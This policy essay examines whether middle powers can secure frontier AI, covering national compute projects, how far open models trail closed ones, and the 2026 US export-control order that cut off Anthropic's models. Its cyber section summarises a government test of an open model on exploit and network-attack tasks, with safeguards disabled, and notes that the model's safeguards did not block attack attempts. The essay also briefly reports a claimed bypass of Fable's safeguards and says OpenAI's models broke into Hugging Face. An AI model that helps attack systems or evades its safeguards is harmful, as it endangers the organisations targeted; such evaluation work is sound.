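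That number has grown from one in January 2023 to 184 in mid-2026, across 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). The money is much more concentrated. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* attributes nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment to the United Arab Emirates and Japan, though its totals mix announced plans with money already spent. Outside the ten biggest spenders, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, which is what Anthropic spends on compute in about three days.

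More than three-fifths of the projects in the CNAS index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, have a known American partner. CNAS counts as a partner any supplier whose technology is critical to a project, even without a formal partnership. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent after the index came out in April 2026, which could mean more domestic work or less disclosure. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS finds it hard to envision any sovereign computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

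The Gulf states have money and energy but import almost everything else they need to build AI. Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the American company Oracle operates it. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the UAE had trouble persuading Washington to let it import chips, so it was in no position to ask for guaranteed access to models as well. HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, also needs US permission to import chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 top-end Blackwell chips.

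South Korea has done more actual training. A group led by SK Telecom built a model called A.X K1 from scratch with government support and published the weights. Training took about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. The model has 519 billion parameters, of which it uses 33 billion at a time, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments. At six operations per active parameter per token, a common rule of thumb, training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of California's threshold for a frontier model. At the chip rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3 an hour, the final run would have cost roughly $3 million to $8 million. A country can therefore train a large model quite cheaply on imported chips and still be far from the frontier.

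The same goes for most other attempts. CNAS knows of 21 state-backed projects that train models from scratch. About two-thirds of such models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. France's Mistral has been more successful commercially. Other governments build on its models, and Leicht says it still has a decent share of the American market. But he also counts it among the companies that have not come close to the frontier.

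As part of Europe's public response, the EU wants to support large AI data centres called "gigafactories". Broadband Breakfast's *Europe's 'Middle Powers' Face Structural Challenges in AI Race* (2026) reports that Leicht told a conference in May 2026 that investment in them lagged behind American levels, partly because European projects rely more on public money and cautious investors. Brookings doubts that scattered national projects in the low billions can change the strategic balance. The first premise looks true in 2026 for any single country that does not produce frontier AI.

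### A pooled project

It might not be true for a group. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, worked out what a coalition of democracies would need to build a frontier laboratory. He wrote it just after the American order against Anthropic in June, and invites readers to take it either as a plan or as proof that no such plan could work. His total is about $500 billion over four years, and these are the main items:

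| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, in secure data centres | $275–300bn |
| Staff | $65bn |
| Rented chips and existing state supercomputers, until the data centres open | $25bn |
| Buying up existing AI companies, such as Mistral and Cohere | $25bn |
| Energy, power generation and grid improvements | $13bn |

Leicht says his numbers could be off by a lot, but they hold up reasonably well. The chips would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, which would cost $190 billion to $230 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. He budgets more because a newcomer would have to pay extra in a crowded market. A Blackwell chip does somewhat more than twice the work of an H100, so the project would have over four times the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre.

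The budget is still tight, averaging $125 billion a year for everything. Anthropic's five biggest compute contracts alone will cost an estimated $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered, according to Tom's Hardware. If the leaders kept increasing their spending three- or fourfold a year, the project would fall behind well before its fourth year. But they may not be able to sustain that pace, because the top laboratories may soon use so much of the world's compute that their growth depends on how fast total chip production can expand, according to Epoch AI. Such a slowdown would help anyone trying to catch up.

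Leicht's ideal coalition would include the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. He expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to stay out at first, because they still hope to do better through their own ties with Washington. The likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. They would commit most of their money at the start, with no way to withdraw it. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without full voting rights.

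The laboratory would be a company run like an American one, with governments kept at a distance. Each member would appoint a senior official, whom Leicht calls a "czar", to pass messages between its government and the researchers. About seven founders would get packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars each. Some 150 senior researchers would earn $5 million to $8 million a year, and the laboratory would employ about 3,000 other technical staff. Leicht wants most of them to come from the leading laboratories because they would bring unpublished techniques, and he admits that this is close to industrial espionage. This kind of hiring may not work for much longer, because the leading laboratories are dividing up their secrets more carefully.

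The project would depend on the United States from the start. It would need Nvidia's chips, whose sale the US government could block. It would also need American coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, because they already do much of the work inside frontier laboratories. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that researchers without them would be "a lot slower", and that starting with Chinese open models would be harder still. If the US government blocks chip sales, he proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold its own exports, such as lithography machines. He also hopes that Americans would not take the project seriously enough to stop it early.

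Leicht still expects the joint venture not to happen. He doubts that any treasury would pay for a speculative project that has no clear customers and would have to invest in American infrastructure. The United States could retaliate in unrelated areas, such as by imposing tariffs or sharing less intelligence, or offer one member a better deal to leave. Governments would also take too long to decide. Leicht thinks a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the price, and by the time governments agreed to that, the figure might be nearer $1 trillion. For now he would rather see allies supply things the American AI industry needs. He would change his mind if that failed and governments became willing to pay.

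guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, replies that holding a coalition together is the hard part of either plan, so middle powers should first try using one to bargain for access, which is far cheaper.

Together, the EU, Canada and Australia could probably pay for a serious attempt, since $125 billion a year is roughly half a per cent of their combined output. The first premise is therefore weaker for a coalition of rich countries than for any of its members. But the attempt might fail, and at the moment they are unwilling to make it. American permission is a more serious obstacle than money, because the coalition could not buy the 3 million chips it needs if the US did not allow Nvidia to sell them.

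### How far Airbus is a precedent

Leicht borrows his ownership model from Airbus, in which governments took the early risk and kept a stake. French and West German manufacturers formed Airbus in 1970, with state backing, to compete with American aircraft makers. The partnership was unstable at first, with the British government pulling out in 1969 and Britain rejoining ten years later. Airbus's first airliner, the A300, flew on American engines, so a European rival to an American industry can start with imported parts. Winter-Levy and co-authors give other examples of large bets that paid off, including Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

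But Airbus did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. Like Galileo, it could succeed despite being late, because an aircraft design sells for decades. A new frontier laboratory would not have decades to catch up. The American government also had much less reason to block sales of jet engines to Airbus than it would have to block sales of chips to a project that openly aimed to match America's most closely guarded technology.

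### Whether a cheaper method could close the gap

All these figures are based on other countries using the same methods as the American companies. ECFR suggests that they look for different methods instead, arguing that present ones may soon reach their limits. It also argues that research on AI for the physical world could help Europe in robotics even if it never produced a rival general model. Two well-known groups working on alternatives are Ami, the Paris company of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by his colleague Yoshua Bengio.

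Leicht calls such efforts long shots. If a better method exists, he thinks the companies with the most compute and staff have a good chance of finding it first, and they could also adopt one that somebody else published. The probability of a breakthrough is hard to estimate. A government can reasonably fund a few attempts, but relying on one to succeed would be harder to justify.

A less ambitious hope is to match the leaders with much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. Copying the leaders helps somewhat. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months, and several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leaders can copy too, and they keep improving while a follower trains its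 next model.

Training on the answers of a stronger model, known as distillation, seems to help more. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, though probably not a tenfold one. But distillation requires the rival's model to be available, which is a weakness for a country worried about losing access.

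### Who sells sovereign AI

Companies that governments want to depend on less also sell them products meant to reduce that dependence. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has promoted sovereign AI to governments since at least 2023. In *'Sovereign AI' is political branding*, the technology investor Benaich (2025) calls the result closer to "digital colonialism". He cites Stargate UAE, a $20 billion data-centre project with OpenAI that relies entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure. Other companies now offer something similar, and Stanford HAI's *Sovereignty for Sale* surveys the market.

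The US government supports these sales. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes a federal programme in which groups of American companies compete for help selling complete AI packages abroad. *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, reports from India's AI summit in February 2026 that many countries want sovereignty as protection against dependence on American technology, while the US government presents it as something American technology can provide.

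This criticism is right about where the money goes, but it can understate the difference between subscribing to a model and owning chips. CNAS says that a national data centre with American chips only moves a country's exposure from one part of the American industry to another. But an American company can end a model subscription overnight, while chips that a government already owns will normally keep working for years, even if it can't buy more. That gives the country time to adjust, which Ukraine did not have off Crimea. The protection also depends on who runs the equipment. If Oracle operates a data centre in Abu Dhabi, American law still applies to Oracle.

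### The cost of running a model instead

Most governments that talk about sovereign AI want to run a model on their own territory, adapt it to their languages and keep their data at home, rather than match the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski draw their main distinction between these two aims. They think most countries can control the running of models, their data and how public services use AI, but cannot train models at the pace of the leaders.

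Running a model is much cheaper than developing one because someone else has already paid for the experiments and the training. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 million per megawatt a year, including the chips, and its earlier model of a 100-megawatt site gave $10.8 million. At those rates, a ten-megawatt site, with room for about 5,000 Blackwell-class chips, would cost a government around $100 million a year, though small sites may cost more per megawatt. The cost also depends heavily on how long the chips last. The one-gigawatt site would cost about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

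How much capacity a country needs depends on how heavily it uses AI. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving its customers in the first half of 2026, less than half what it spent on research and internal use. Serving one mid-sized country would take only a fraction of that $2.38 billion today, though it would take more if AI agents took over a lot of office work.

Switzerland's Apertus model is a modest example of what local control can achieve. Swiss developers trained it from scratch, and it is well below the frontier. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS.

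Poorer countries can afford much less. The University of Cape Town is using an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million to set up shared computing for African researchers. It aims to serve about 100 users in the first year and 300 by the third.

A country with plenty of its own chips still needs a model. Of the 25 state-backed model projects that disclose what they started from, 14 use Meta's Llama, so they rely on weights that an American company chose to publish.

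## Whether open or rival models are a good enough substitute

The second premise is that substitutes for frontier AI, chiefly open-weight models, are not good enough. Winter-Levy and co-authors call the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives the frontier premium. The larger the premium, the more lasting harm a country suffers when it loses access to the American models it uses.

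Another company's closed model offers less protection, because that company's government can restrict it too. Chinese models have also trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

### How far behind open models are

The most common measure of the frontier premium is the number of months since the best closed model was only as good as the best open model is now. Epoch AI calculated this lag for each day from January to late May 2026, using an index that combines many tests, and got an average of four months. That count is generous to open models, which only had to be plausibly as good as the older closed model, given the uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the lag was six months.

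The gap on the same index averaged 8 points. The frontier rises by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is almost seven months of progress. Points are hard to compare between indices, though. On one index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports. On another of the firm's indices, the scores are 337 and 368. Kimi's score is 28 per cent lower than Claude's on the first index and 8 per cent lower on the second.

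Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, converts the second pair of scores into dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Its lag grows by a day every day, and so does the lag of open models in general until a better one comes out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, came out on 1 December and was 177 days behind, so a country that wants to avoid Chinese models gives up about three more months. Europe also has a new option. Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026), but Kimi K3.1 Pro still led all open models in December.

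Open models were still three months behind on 3 December, by Raschka's measure. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* had extended a trend line to forecast that the gap would close that day. But Doubleword's average gap across 18 tests had barely changed from just under five months. Much of the improvement had been in coding, where open models went from 15 months behind to one or two.

Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, based on results from 17 benchmarks. Epoch AI says this may be because developers of open models tune them harder for the public tests. An evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier,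 according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The true gap may be larger still, because the leading companies also have unreleased models.

Test scores also leave out much of what makes a model useful at work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K3 a higher combined score than Claude Fable 5, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the products Anthropic has built around its model.

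### Cyber security and the test of Kimi K3

A general average is a poor guide to the tasks a state would most hate to lose. Of these, governments have tested cyber security most thoroughly. In mid-2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

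UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026 and published the results a week after the model's release, before Moonshot had made the weights public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model can get towards exploiting each of 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

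| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to the most serious level, out of 41 | 0 | – | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | – | 6 or 7 for the best |

The 76 per cent figure comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, which summarises a news report on the assessment. The other figures come from the institutes themselves and show a wide gap on the hardest tasks, even though Kimi K3 was only about three months behind at launch on Raschka's general measure.

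The institutes describe the results as preliminary. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than the scores suggest. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run, and its overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench. The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tests, which helps criminals as much as it helps a government's security team.

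A model's skill at attacking is only a rough guide to how useful it is in defence, although both involve finding flaws. An open model can help in a real emergency. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into the company in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which organisations with access to the best closed models can find and fix their weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities from an open model. A country without that access has no time to prepare, because it gets the open model on the same day as the attackers.

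### Tasks that need the best model and tasks that do not

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that national AI plans may depend on working out which uses need frontier models and which can rely on "good enough" AI. A useful test is whether a task gets harder when somebody else has a better model. Translating a tax form doesn't get harder, so once an open model can do it reliably, a frontier model adds almost nothing, however good it becomes. Defending a bank's network does, because better models make attackers more capable. The same is true of military planning and of any business whose foreign competitors use the best tools.

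Waiting also saves money on tasks of fixed difficulty. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents to 0.04 cents a question. At the 13-fold rate, a country that gets a capability four months late pays less than half of what the first users paid.

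Open models are also often cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 a task with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 with GLM-5.2. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro was far larger, at $12.50 against $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. A government that ran the models itself would have to buy or rent the chips, and the largest open models need many. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even when compressed it takes about eight Blackwell-class chips just to hold one copy in memory.

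### Why the lag might stay short

Followers have so far copied each major advance fairly quickly. Cloutier and colleagues divide the recent history of AI into three periods, which began with chatbots, reasoning models and agents. In each period, one company took the lead and the others then worked out what it had done. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the first reliable agent. They find that this delay has roughly halved with each period. But by the time open models match the first closed model of a period, the leaders have released better ones.

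Distillation speeds up the copying and needs little data by industry standards. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, while MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model owes its performance to distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

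Distillation may also explain why open models do so much better on some tasks than on others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's weak cyber results. Epoch AI thinks distillation saves far more compute for a few narrow skills than for general ability, and that developers still need large-scale training by trial and error to produce good reasoning.

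Cheaper computing also helps followers, because the same budget buys a better model each year. But leaders benefit just as much, so cheaper computing alone lets followers match last year's best models without narrowing their gap with the leaders.

### Why the lag might grow

The leading companies could prevent distillation by keeping their best models to themselves or selling them only to selected customers, and they have become better at detecting it. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but delayed it. An unnamed source told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that these safeguards were part of the reason.

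Chinese developers are also short of compute. Z.ai and MiniMax together spent less than a tenth as much on it as Anthropic did in 2025. Moonshot rents most of its training compute abroad, and a person familiar with the company told Reuters that losing all of that overseas compute would stretch the time between major releases from six months to a year or more. Its Kimi K4 model might then not appear until the middle of 2027. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that limits on distillation and on compute affect different stages of training. Distillation mostly improves a model after its basic training, so blocking it delays smaller updates first. A shortage of compute delays the large training runs behind flagship models.

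Longer intervals between releases would increase the lag considerably. Suppose that each flagship starts three months behind, as Kimi K3 did, and that nobody else releases a better open model in between. With a release every six months, the lag would grow from three months to nine and average six. With a release every year, it would grow to 15 months and average nine. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag of Chinese models could reach nine months.

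Chinese chips may eventually make up the shortfall. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei, but according to figures from Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip does only a twenty-fifth as much low-precision arithmetic as Nvidia's Rubin. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of Western systems.

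The leaders can also use more AI in their own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected that this could widen the gap in ability within a few years, even if the gap in compute stayed the same. A follower that copies a published method does not get this benefit, which comes from running many copies of a model the follower does not have.

Finally, companies may stop publishing their best weights. Alibaba released its large Qwen 4 model only through an API, and Meta has moved away from its earlier commitment to open models, though it reportedly plans to release open versions eventually. Baidu moved toward open models after DeepSeek's success. The supply of good open models depends on a handful of such decisions, and states that don't produce models control none of them.

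### How governments can restrict open models

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open weights are a more capable hedge than people commonly assume, but also more exposed to politics. The US government could make them less useful. It reviews some closed models under a voluntary framework that reportedly does not cover open ones, but that could change. In Just Security, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department discusses whether to restrict Chinese models and calls for the government to test them faster. If Washington forbade American cloud companies to host Chinese models, countries that rent computing from those companies would lose a convenient way to run the models.

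China could also tell its developers to stop publishing weights, for instance if it decided that open models helped its rivals or were too dangerous. At present it has a diplomatic reason not to, because free models make its offer of AI cooperation to other countries more attractive. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes how Xi Jinping promised such cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia in July 2026, through a new international organisation.

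The most concrete restriction so far is on chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent them abroad. As a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. That limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips and also applies to companies from 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

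That many H100s would need about seven months to do the computation that Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, its January 2026 model. The rule can also cover chips that a data centre installed years ago, if it starts renting them to such a company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Some operators that already have such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them. A court might strike down the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and that the department had backed a bill to give it authority over such rentals.

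For non-producer states, the rule could lower the quality of future open models, since most of the best ones come from Chinese developers. It also restricts some countries directly, because suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company headquartered in the United States and the supplier meets reporting requirements. A Brazilian ministry that wanted new chips to run an open model would therefore need American permission, while an American cloud company in Brazil would not.

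A government can keep the weights it has already downloaded, but they will fall further behind newer models. If a country downloaded a model 8 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index and could not replace it, the model would be about 22 points behind a year later at the current pace of progress. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4o in late 2024 and GPT-5. A gap that size would matter to a cyber-defence agency, though perhaps not to a tax office.

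### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and co-authors, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, think a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is. Combining these two factors gives four scenarios. They place Chokepoint World where progress is fast and the premium is large. The positions of the other three in the table below are inferred from their names. The last column shows what each scenario would mean for the second premise.

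| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Does the premise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Yes, for most important uses |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Yes, but downloaded models age slowly |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Only where a short lag is costly |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | No |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. More compute brings large gains, the leaders learn to block distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips, so the gap between American and Chinese models grows quickly. The US government has the means and a reason to restrict the best systems, especially as their military and cyber abilities increase, and the public may not get access to them at all.

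The pace of progress and the size of the lead are linked, as Winter-Levy and co-authors acknowledge, because heavy use of compute can increase both. Even if followers stay the same number of months behind, faster progress widens the gap in capability. A four-month lag is worth less than 5 points on Epoch AI's index at the current pace, but would be worth more than 9 if the pace doubled. For the leaders' advantage to stay small as progress speeds up, followers would have to catch up faster than they do now.

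As of December 2026, open models are a good enough substitute for most routine government and office work, which they can do a few months after the leading models and often more cheaply. Neither open nor rival models are good enough for the hardest cyber tasks. The chip rule and the defences against distillation both push towards Chokepoint World, though how much they slow the next Chinese models won't be clear until well into 2027. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns governments against assuming that they will always find AI somewhere, because those that assume this may end up scrambling for access at the last moment, on whatever terms are available.

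## When a producer state cuts off access

The third premise is that producer states can withhold access to frontier AI, and in some circumstances would. In June 2026 the US government cut off allies as well as rivals, then reversed its decision within three weeks. It clearly has the power to do this, at least with models that run on American companies' servers. It is less clear that the government would keep a friendly country cut off long enough to cause lasting harm.

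### How export controls reached AI models

American controls on AI started with hardware. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and it later extended the restrictions to places where buyers might pass chips on to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the policy to a fear of what a rival might do if it reached AGI first.

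In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe them, eighteen close allies got preferential access to American chips, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and all other countries faced a cap on how much computing power they could import. Some American allies were in this middle tier and objected. The framework also put model weights under export control for the first time, though only those of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

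The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing the rule, while Harvard Law Review says the government rescinded it. Either way, the tiers no longer apply. Officials promised a replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, but a year later there was still no general framework. The tiers had been unpopular, but under them each government knew which restrictions it faced.

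The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations stayed in force. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains two features that make them fast and far-reaching. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. The department had already used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

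### The withdrawal of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies and agencies access to Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company would not sell it to the public. In early June it extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, as Winter-Levy and co-authors recount. The EU also received an offer of access after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, essentially the same model with added safeguards.

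Three days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) adds that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to tell which customers were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone but left its older models running.

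The government and Anthropic disagreed about the reason for the order, and Rozenshtein sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The two sides were also on bad terms. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the new order.

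On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. Mythos 5 could go without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). All the organisations were American. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The public regained access to Fable the next day.

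| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Mythos | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Selected partners, some of them abroad | Anyone |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | Selected American organisations | No customers |
| From 1 July | The same organisations, with international partners to follow | Anyone |

At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to the arrangement becoming a "long-term default". The administration approved a general release on 8 July.

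The restrictions alarmed allied governments. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. At the G7 summit in Evian that month, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted such partners to help shape the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The EU refused to negotiate over its own legislation. But despite their anger about the restrictions, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain pact, a week before Axios reported Sharaf's remarks.

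### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department had to stretch its export rules to cover people who only use a model over the internet, because the weights never leave the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that the department still has this advice on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control law, which suggests that members thought the law did not already cover it.

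Lutnick's letter also relied on a rule meant to keep technology away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls applying that rule to every foreigner unprecedented. Rozenshtein still finds the legal basis plausible on its face, because the regulations may cover some model outputs, such as material that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Whether that could justify a ban on all foreign use would depend on how well Anthropic's safeguards worked. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

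These doubts offer other countries little protection. A company that has 90 minutes to comply and faces possible prosecution will probably obey before it challenges the order. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, which is very little time for a court case. Congress could also settle the question in the government's favour by passing the remote-access bill.

### Review before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order on new models. It asks companies to show the government their most capable systems up to 30 days before wider release, but expressly creates no compulsory licence. A draft had asked for 90 days, but industry figures and advisers such as Sacks lobbied against it, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for which models are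 covered. After participating companies show the government their models, officials help choose the trusted partners who get them next, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

Critics doubt that the system is voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that every developer saw what had happened to Anthropic and concluded that it had to take part. A White House official has denied that the government approves private companies' releases. But two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government was deciding who got the newest models early, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Sacks had said the order would apply only to big jumps in cyber ability, not to routine updates.

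The administration finished the detailed framework in August but kept it secret, so outsiders can't check what it says. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That is the most important unknown for other countries.

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior official told Politico the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The institute had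 tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which only certain American organisations could use.

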